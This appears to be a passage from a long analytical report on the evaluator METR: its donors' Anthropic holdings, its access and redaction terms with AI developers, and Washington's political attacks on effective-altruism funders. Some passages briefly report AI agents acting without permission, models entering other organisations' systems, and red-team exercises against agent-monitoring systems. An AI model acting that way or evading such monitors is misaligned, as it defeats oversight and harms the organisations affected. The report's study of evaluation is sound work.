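A single evaluation would rarely halve a company's value. If a harsh report lowered the share price by 5%, the same evaluator would lose 0.9% of its budget. If it instead softened the report, someone found out, and a tenth of its other funding disappeared, it would lose 7%. An evaluator that cared only about money would therefore gain by softening the report if the chance of discovery was below about 13% (0.9 divided by 7). The chance might well be that low, because developers can redact evidence from reports. Secrecy may therefore contribute more to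 the danger of this conflict than the size of the shareholding does.

An evaluator like Epoch, which gets 96% of its donations from a funder with about half its assets in Anthropic, would lose about 24% of its donations if the stock fell 50%. The same fall would reduce an evaluator's budget by only 2% if 4% of that budget came from a donor who owned nothing but Anthropic shares.

The calculation probably overstates the danger in the short run. A foundation can keep its grants steady by selling other assets, and Coefficient Giving has recently had more money for AI safety than it could spend. But the calculation also leaves out other donors who hold the same stock and would lose money at the same time. Gains also matter, and Bass emphasised them. In the example, a doubling of the share price would add 18% to the evaluator's budget.

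METR's exposure to money from AI companies could grow. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, and Semafor expects Coefficient Giving to be one of the two main channels for this money. The forum post *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* raises the question of what happens when an AI company's workforce becomes the main source of funds for the organisations meant to oversee that company. METR's rule against gifts from developers' employees protects it only from the most direct form of this dependence.

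### Gyges's argument

Gyges published his own criticism two days after Bass. He discusses METR's finances, but most of his argument does not depend on METR's donors owning Anthropic shares.

Gyges's most serious objection concerns the social ties and shared research centre that METR has disclosed. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and he thinks METR would fail a similar test. He challenges METR either to hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public or to sue him. The review is a good idea, because METR can easily afford it and the phrase "strong social ties" in its disclosure could mean two acquaintances or half the team that assesses Anthropic.

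Gyges also objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic. A bank supervisor works for the government, the bank cannot turn the supervisor away, and bankers who break the law can go to prison. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges argues that Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. He calls Amodei's comparison with banks a "malicious lie" and considers METR complicit because METR did not correct it.

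The objection about authority is sound, but the accusation goes too far. Amodei said openly that Anthropic was acting voluntarily and that he wanted governments to require the same of other companies. METR had also been modest about its role for years. In its earlier clarification about auditing, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability", and that its main aim was to develop methods that governments, companies or other evaluators could use. But it wrote this long before anyone proposed to embed it in Anthropic, and readers of Amodei's essay would have benefited from hearing it again.

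Amodei later moved some way towards Gyges's position. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) outlined possible legislation that would require embedded evaluators and, separately, testing and auditing. A law could stop a developer from removing its evaluators entirely, but if the developer could still choose which evaluator to admit, METR might lose its place to a more lenient competitor.

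Gyges doubts that METR has even a handful of people working directly on evaluations. This seems exaggerated, since METR's website names 25 technical staff, although many of them do research rather than assess companies. A few people with good access could check whether Anthropic ran a particular safety test before training a model. But the comparison with bank supervision suggests something closer to watching everything the company does, which a few people could not do.

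When Anthropic announced METR's access in October, it was also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and with Accenture, and was talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Using more evaluators adds staff and makes friendships with people at Anthropic less common among them, but it does not give any evaluator more authority, because Anthropic chose them all.

### The campaigners' objection

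Some of the harshest criticism of evaluators comes from people who fear AI as much as METR does. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations help developers and that donors should consider ending their support for evaluations. The essay is about METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute in general, not Amodei's proposal.

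Its main argument is that evaluations reduce danger only if the law stops companies from releasing models that fail. The author knew of no model that any company had blocked, delayed or restricted because of an outside evaluation. The author also argues that evaluations take up money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for such a law, and that they shift the burden of proof. The author thinks a company whose work might cause human extinction should have to prove the work is safe, whereas evaluators let the company go ahead unless someone demonstrates a danger.

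The author also criticizes METR for refusing developers' money, arguing that an evaluator that tests models without charge uses donations and taxes to do the companies' work for them, "with no strings attached". If developers would otherwise have paid for the same tests, donors have in effect given money to some of the richest companies in the world. But developers would probably not have paid for some of the work, such as METR's comparison of several companies.

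In reply to the essay, one commenter listed AI laws in the European Union, California, New York, Texas and South Korea, and wrote that evaluators' work had often been instrumental in getting such laws passed. The same commenter compared AI with medicines in the United States, where manufacturers did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962, after a public outcry and decades of weaker rules. Another commenter pointed out that legislators would find it easier to require evaluations if competent evaluators already existed. These are good replies to the claim that evaluations are useless without a ban, but they do not show that the next million dollars would do more good at METR than at a campaign group. The essay's author is not neutral on that question either, because the essay recommends ControlAI to donors.

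The essay's most serious factual claim is that unnamed insiders cannot criticise AI companies in public because they would lose access to the models. Readers cannot check this. Apollo's public quarrel with OpenAI in November 2026 shows that at least one evaluator was willing to risk losing access.

### Alarm or leniency

METR's critics disagree about which way it is biased. Gyges expects it to be too gentle with Anthropic, because METR's staff have friends there and need the company's permission to do their work. The ControlAI adviser expects evaluators to reassure the public about AI in general. Bass also expects leniency towards Anthropic, but he accuses METR's funders of spreading alarm. He claims they support the Tarbell Center, which publishes articles about the dangers of AI in publications such as *TIME*, and that they are therefore "selling the problem, and then selling the solution".

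Bass's two charges can both be true if METR exaggerates the danger of AI as a technology and treats Anthropic as the most responsible developer. A frightening report on Anthropic's models would seem to hurt the company, but in that case METR's reports would lead to stricter rules for everyone and a better reputation for Anthropic. Bass similarly argues that fear creates hype for Anthropic's models and could bring regulation that suits the company.

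One commenter on the ControlAI adviser's essay came close to recommending a bias towards alarm. The commenter argued that truthfully reporting that a model cannot yet cause a catastrophe may make people complacent, and that it could be more cooperative to "selectively share information" that moves them to act. The commenter admitted that this was not a solid basis for decisions. There is no sign that METR shares information selectively in this way, but anyone who fears a catastrophe will be somewhat tempted to do so, and METR hires many such people.

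No single one of these accusations fits all of METR's published results. METR found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months, which supports people who expect rapid and dangerous progress. In its trial with programmers, the participants overestimated how much AI tools helped them, which supports people who think the progress is overhyped. METR also concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, a result an alarmist would be unlikely to choose to report.

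The most relevant case came after the dispute, in November, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) led with the finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. The finding was embarrassing for Anthropic, and METR published it within weeks of getting employee-like access, though an investor might have read it as good news. METR also wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Bias would matter most with such evidence, because an honest researcher could reach different conclusions and readers cannot check it.

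Comparing METR's treatment of different companies would give better evidence. METR has run a pilot assessment that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If METR was lenient towards Anthropic, it should have drawn milder conclusions about Anthropic than about a rival with similar evidence against it. Someone with access to the unredacted material would have to judge whether the evidence was similar. A second evaluator with different funders and no friends at Anthropic could also review METR's material, and both evaluators could write down their conclusions before comparing them. Accenture would be a poor choice for this because Anthropic pays it, and a government institute would be better.

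Neither comparison could detect a bias that METR shared with the second evaluator or applied to every company equally, such as a general tendency to be alarmist. To test for such a bias, METR could publish forecasts and let others count how many came true. If it gave a 30% probability to each of 20 separate events, such as an AI agent getting out of its test environment at a particular company within a year, about six should happen. METR would look alarmist if only one did and complacent if twelve did. It would need to forecast many small incidents, because the catastrophes it worries about most are too rare to count.

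## METR inside AI companies in 2026

Donations pay METR's staff, but only developers can give them access to unreleased models and internal documents. Each developer attaches conditions to this access that determine how much METR can tell the public. In 2026 METR obtained better conditions than before, though the companies still controlled most of the evidence.

### Company approval of METR's text

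OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 before it was published. Replying to a reader, Lucas Sato, a member of METR's technical staff, listed what had been redacted: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also considered company review reasonable for a document that METR did not intend as formal oversight. That position became harder to defend after Amodei's proposal of September 2026.

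Anthropic still had some influence over METR's wording in the same month. METR (2026) summarized its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model it had examined before release under an unpaid agreement. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the version in Anthropic's system card. METR could use the model for ten business days, but it relied mainly on its own earlier research and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It is fair for a company to edit its own system card, but METR also posted the same text on its own website, where readers could not tell which sentences, if any, Anthropic had changed.

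### The Frontier Risk Report

METR published the first of its planned industry-wide risk assessments in May 2026. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start to operate without anyone's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and supplied non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

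The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR structure and negotiate the agreements. METR's biggest gain was that no company had the right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

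Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without METR telling the public that it had taken part. Companies gave this approval after METR had prepared the private reports, so a company could learn what METR thought of it before deciding whether to stay.

The companies' right to leave could have distorted the whole report. If six companies had joined and the two with the weakest safeguards had left, the public would have read about the other four and taken the result as a picture of the industry. There is no sign that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out. The right to leave also gave companies leverage over redactions, since METR could lose all of a company's material by arguing too hard about one item.

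Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. According to METR, the companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and readers got no specific notice of these removals.

METR also said that its need for good relations with the companies was one reason it offered the silent exit, and led it to set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". A careful evaluator should leave out claims it cannot defend, but METR did not say whether it held flattering claims to the same standard, and it may have been less strict with them.

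METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, which was a larger loss for readers. Donations had allowed METR to study four rivals at once, but the public did not get the ranking such a study could have produced. Outsiders also cannot easily use the report to check whether METR is gentler with Anthropic than with OpenAI. METR may have had little choice, because a company that expected to come last would have had good reason to leave.

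METR stood by its conclusions and considered the pilot an excellent step forward. It also wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers its models pose, some of them harshly. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

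Anthropic still gave METR more access afterwards. METR staff began an eleven-week assessment at the company on 12 August, and on 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. This is evidence against the fear that an evaluator will lose access after one harsh review. But it comes from only one company, which had publicly committed to outside scrutiny. A developer that wants people to believe its safety claims may even prefer a critical evaluator, because a critic's approval is more convincing.

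Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace in its offices, and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. METR can tell readers about the redactions. Anthropic argues for this arrangement by saying that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can study that material and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

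Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Tests are particularly hard to repeat when the evaluator works inside a company. Any competent group can rerun METR's tests on a public model, but not a study of internal records that only METR has seen.

Access can also begin informally. In March 2026, METR described a project, initiated by an Anthropic staff member, in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. METR's *Updates* lists a similar exercise at OpenAI in October, which METR shared with Redwood Research. The personal ties that worry METR's critics may also help it get invitations. Stricter rules on friendships with developers' staff would make METR look more independent, but they could also reduce its access.

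### The November assessment

METR published the results of its eleven weeks at Anthropic on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff, who held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR could not easily have paid to use another company's model instead, since Anthropic would presumably have objected to a rival's model processing its confidential records.

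*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. It alone controlled its methods and conclusions.

A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, its central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. Without access, nobody outside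 Anthropic could have known that the company was less sure in private. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

In the main assessment, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Anthropic had redacted most of METR's best evidence.

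Readers can still examine the benchmark results. METR's main analysis, which used an index combining scores from many benchmarks, found progress 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. These figures are consistent with the pace of progress having doubled or barely increased. METR based its judgement partly on evidence that the public cannot see. The team was not unanimous, and outsiders cannot tell whether the redacted material would have supported the doubters.

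METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It used this right fully and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR still found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

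Most of METR's employees may be in a similar position. Under confidentiality rules METR (2026) described in February, only the researchers directly involved may know about the most sensitive matters, such as the capabilities of unreleased models, and they discuss these matters using codenames. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, based her public comments on her reading of her colleagues' report. She went further than the companion review, writing that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. METR evidently lets its staff draw unwelcome conclusions about a company that is hosting their colleagues.

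Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, made a similar argument and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. This reason is respectable because METR itself fears that AI will advance faster than people can control it, and publishing methods for faster research would add to that danger. But a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets could give the same reason for the same redactions.

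Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which appears to be broader than the "certain sensitive findings" covered by the October terms. Most of the work took place before Anthropic announced those terms. Nearly everything METR learned inside the company was non-public, so METR could promise readers very little evidence in advance. Later reports by the embedded team will show whether the narrower wording makes a practical difference.

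### The British committee's request

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full report. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December (White 2026). White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the refusal "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

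Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He acknowledged that there were reasons not to publish the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a parliamentary committee. In his view, Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's argument is stronger. Members of Parliament do not build AI models, so Anthropic's reason for the redactions applies to them only if the report leaks. A leak is a real possibility, and a committee with its staff is probably harder to secure than six evaluators using company equipment. But Anthropic could let members read the report in a supervised room without giving them copies. It could also ask the UK AI Security Institute, which White's letter describes as a partner, to check METR's reasoning and report to the committee.

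METR could not settle the matter by handing over the report, because Anthropic decided who could read it. Donors paid for METR's work, but presumably they cannot see the redacted evidence either.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if that was the only way to get the report. He regretted losing, among other things, METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. He suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence. Congress would not need Anthropic's permission, which METR needs however much money its donors give.

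### Whether donor money gave METR leverage

METR charges no fee, which gives it more leverage in negotiations because it would lose no income if a developer turned it away. Donations also helped it plan an industry-wide report that no company had ordered. They presumably paid for legal advice and the security that developers expect before they share secrets. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its computer systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

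A developer that refuses access deprives METR of evidence, regardless of who funds METR. The developer risks only some embarrassment, and avoids even that if it can withdraw without the public knowing. One reader of the Frontier Risk Report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

Donations may increase that need. In August, METR announced $71 million in commitments for work that includes company risk assessments, incident investigations and the study of how much AI is speeding up its own development. METR can measure publicly released models without special permission, but it cannot do much of this work without access to the companies. If developers refused access, METR would struggle to do the work its donors were funding, despite having plenty of money. Those donors might then give less, so METR has an indirect financial reason to keep developers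 content even though it takes none of their money.

The terms METR obtained in 2026 varied a good deal:

| Publication | The developer's control | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Silent exit and redaction of non-public information, but no right of approval | Redactions it judged highly relevant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June | OpenAI had to approve the text | That the review did not change its conclusions or tone |
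| Claude Mythos 5.1 evaluation, September | Anthropic could edit the text | That Anthropic could review and edit it |
| Assessment of Anthropic, November | Redaction of any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

The kind of publication explains these differences better than the source or size of METR's funding. Developers kept control over the text of evaluations tied to a model's release, when an unfavorable sentence could do immediate commercial harm, and gave METR more freedom in broader studies. METR relied on donations throughout, so its source of funding cannot explain the differences. The size of its budget does not explain them well either, because METR began the pilot in February, before it had raised most of the $71 million, and still accepted company review in June and September as the money came in.

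Apollo Research's November agreement with OpenAI resembled METR's terms at Anthropic, even though Apollo has investors and accepts fees from developers. If donor funding were decisive, METR should have obtained clearly better terms. The comparison is rough because OpenAI and Anthropic may differ in how much they are willing to share, and Apollo was dissatisfied with its terms.

Donor funding probably helped METR more in writing its reports than in negotiating access. In May, METR could tell Anthropic that a risk report was badly argued without risking a fee. Independent funding also matters more when readers can see less of the evidence. Readers had to trust METR on much of the November assessment, and they would have had less reason to do so if Anthropic had paid for it.

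METR could use its money as leverage by being willing to proceed without companies that reject its terms. It tentatively plans to repeat the industry-wide exercise in late 2026, and it could announce at the start which companies have joined, so that none could leave in secret. Some companies might refuse these terms, but METR now has enough money to publish a report on the two or three that accept and to list the others it invited.

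## Political criticism in Washington and evaluators' standing with governments

A government can give an evaluator things that no donor can, such as a legal right to inspect a developer or a say in official testing standards, but it can also ignore an evaluator it distrusts. Since 2023, critics in Washington have argued that donors linked to effective altruism steer AI policy by paying the experts who advise on it. These critics mostly targeted funders, fellows and think tanks, and METR seems to have become a direct target only in September 2026.

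### Congressional fellows and RAND

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology experts on temporary assignment in government. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. More than a dozen AI fellows were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who led the Senate's work on AI legislation, one Democrat and two Republicans, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

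The article also covered RAND, which later became METR's partner in the Canary project. Open Philanthropy had let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend its grants to RAND, and Matheny had just joined the trust that oversees Anthropic. In April 2023, a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, emailed a plan for licensing advanced AI to members of another policy network. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked them to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said the draft was not final.

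That December, Politico reported that RAND had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) summarises the report and notes that the order introduced extensive reporting requirements. Among other things, the order required developers of the most powerful models to send the government their safety test results.

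The criticism did not stop the grants. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, 2023), $10.5 million that October (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, 2023), and $2.5 million in 2024 (Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024*, 2024). It also supported RAND's part of Canary in 2025.

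In 2023, Politico criticized Open Philanthropy, Horizon and the think tanks, but not evaluators. METR and RAND began working together in 2024, which gave anyone who objects to RAND's funding a reason to object to METR as well.

### The critics' best case

The critics' strongest argument is about disclosure. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that using Horizon to fund the fellows looked like an attempt to hide their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests.

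Horizon replied that it pursued no particular policies, did not screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's earlier description of the programme slightly weakens that reply. In August 2022 it wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", although it also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer includes this language. Although senators can ignore a fellow's advice, voters need to know who the funder is to take its interests into account.

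Critics also argue that the donors' preferred rules would protect the largest AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, expected that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, predicted instead that rules aimed only at the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare small ones.

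Which of them is right depends on which models the law covers. A licence that costs $5 million to obtain would be trivial for a company that spends $5 billion a year and ruinous for one that spends $10 million. If the law covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, the small company would pay nothing, at least until it tried to catch up with the leaders. The simplest version of the theory is also hard to reconcile with the position of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked "like picking winners".

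The same argument applies to laws that require outside evaluation. Large developers could easily afford it and already know the evaluators. Evaluators would gain a steady supply of work, so they have a financial interest in such laws even if they take no money from developers.

The third complaint is that the donors care about too few problems. Raji worried that a focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden administration's blueprint for AI rights, called the fear of catastrophe "speculative science fiction" and thought Congress might take up AI only once. RAND's spokesperson answered that analysts could study catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time.

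Events have weakened the criticism that these risks are science fiction. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The criticism that other problems are neglected has held up better, since evaluators with the same donors still do far more work on hacking and loss of control than on privacy or bias.

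Even when experts funded by a donor get the policy they want, it is hard to show that the donor caused it. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Matheny, while working in the Biden White House, hired Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China, a policy that Anthropic later defended. But the federal government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary every month, and Buchanan said he answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The article also acknowledges that donors often choose people who already agree with them. Donors can still affect policy by helping those experts build careers while leaving others without support.

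### NIST's grants and Paul Christiano

In December 2023 the argument about donors spread to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST was setting up the US AI Safety Institute and preparing to test AI models. Members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST, complaining that it had not been transparent and had announced no competitive process for its planned research grants.

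According to VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*, the complaint centred on a possible grant to RAND. The criticism was aimed at NIST and would have been fair whoever was going to receive the money. An open competition would also have helped an evaluator such as METR by letting it show that it won public money on merit.

The dispute about Paul Christiano involved evaluators more directly, because he founded ARC, the research group where METR began. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over his expected appointment to the new institute. They feared that his links to effective altruism, and to the related view that the far future should take priority, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also said that NIST had rushed the hiring.

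Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano as "extremely qualified" to work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which Biden had ordered the institute to address. He said it would be a shame if NIST lost its best scientists over one appointment.

The Commerce Department, which runs NIST, appointed Christiano in April. Its announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion*, credited him with launching a leading initiative to evaluate frontier models, "now housed at" METR. Ars Technica looked for public statements from NIST staff who might resign and found none, though staff who feared for their jobs would have been unlikely to announce their plans. The evidence for a revolt is thin because it rests on anonymous sources, of whom there were at least two.

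The reported objections concerned Christiano's beliefs and associations, not METR's work or donors. The department saw his role in starting an evaluator as a reason to hire him. But his appointment created a possible conflict of interest, because a senior official at the institute would have a personal connection to an organisation it might work with.

### Senator Cruz's investigations

In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked four federal agencies to disclose by mid-July which of their AI staff had come from outside organisations under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* quotes his concern that agencies did not have to report these assignments to the government's personnel office. Cruz named Dustin Moskovitz as a funder of AI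 staff at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department.

In September Cruz demanded documents from RAND about its part in the executive order. In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he pointed out that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. The overlap suggests that RAND influenced the order, though other advisers may have made the same recommendations. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant in 2017 and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, but neither company ran or financed Open Philanthropy.

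Later in 2024, Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organisations trying to influence American AI policy had failed to register as foreign agents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) singles out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit that had lobbied federal officials and co-hosted a conference in San Francisco.

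Cruz did not direct any of these inquiries at an evaluator. The last inquiry could still worry Apollo Research, which began in London and advises governments. His letter to RAND was also hostile to official safety testing in general. He described NIST's safety standards as "woke" and objected to requiring companies to send their evaluation results to the government.

President Trump revoked Biden's order when he took office in January 2025, which ended that requirement. This was a loss for anyone who wanted the government to rely on safety tests. Republicans had several objections to the order, including fears about censorship and about slowing the industry, so it is hard to blame the donors for the revocation.

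### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

David Sacks, a technology investor, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. That October he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the company they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic is a developer rather than an independent evaluator, but the accusation resembled the complaints about Open Philanthropy.

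Sacks had left his post as AI "czar" by May 2026 but still had influence. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, played a key role in persuading Trump not to sign an order on AI. In September, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Sacks said the public's fears were "becoming a panic" in an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He argued that developers themselves were responsible for safety.

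Other officials attacked effective altruism by name that month. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to force the military into submission. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) explains the campaign as an attempt to discredit concern about AI before it led to legislation. The movement was an easy target for Republicans, since about 70% of its members lean left.

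METR also drew criticism after Amodei gave it a role in his proposed slowdown. Sacks questioned its ties to Anthropic, and Bass called for a congressional investigation.

Wang (2026) went further in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in October in the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper. Wang alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a compulsory slowdown through a network of political committees, donors, research nonprofits and advocacy groups. The allegation is broad enough to include evaluators. Similar messages and common donors are weak evidence of coordination, because people who share a funder and a set of beliefs will often make the same argument at the same time without planning it. Evidence that a donor had told an evaluator what to find would be much more serious.

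METR's choice of donors gave it little protection from these political attacks, because critics who judge an organisation by its associates are unlikely to study its donor list. A wide range of donors may still reassure officials who look closely at an evaluator's funding.

Few conservatives were likely to defend the donors. Todd reported in 2024 that Good Ventures no longer funded many Republican-leaning think tanks, and Moskovitz had announced in 2016 that he would give $20 million to help defeat Trump. An evaluator that wants to work with governments of either party has a practical reason to seek some donors on the right, even if its existing donors never interfere.

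### The US institute under Trump

The AI Safety Institute survived the change of government in a different form. Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that planned job cuts might end the institute, because most of its staff were new and still on probation. The institute still had supporters in both parties. In May the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House committee on competition with China asked the Commerce Department to expand the institute's role so that it could help the government understand and prepare for China's progress in AI (House China Committee, 2025).

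In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept much of the institute's testing work and was to be the industry's main contact for voluntary testing, with a focus on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

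METR still lists itself as a member of NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group that advises on testing methods. The consortium started in 2024 with more than 200 members, including the big developers, so membership was never much of a distinction. The listing also uses the consortium's old name, so it is weak evidence of METR's current relations with the centre. METR lists no money from the US federal government, so the government had no contract with it to cancel. METR has not said whether it ever sought one.

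In August 2026, it became harder to tell who was testing models for the White House. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies to settle how it would deal with frontier models. The resulting framework stayed secret. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public would not learn which companies the framework covered, how the government would judge their models or who its "trusted partners" were.

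METR or Apollo might be among those partners, or the White House might have excluded both. Either way, the public knows more about who funds METR than about who evaluates models under the government's scheme. Critics who object to hidden influence should find this at least as troubling as Horizon's fellowships.

### The White House accord

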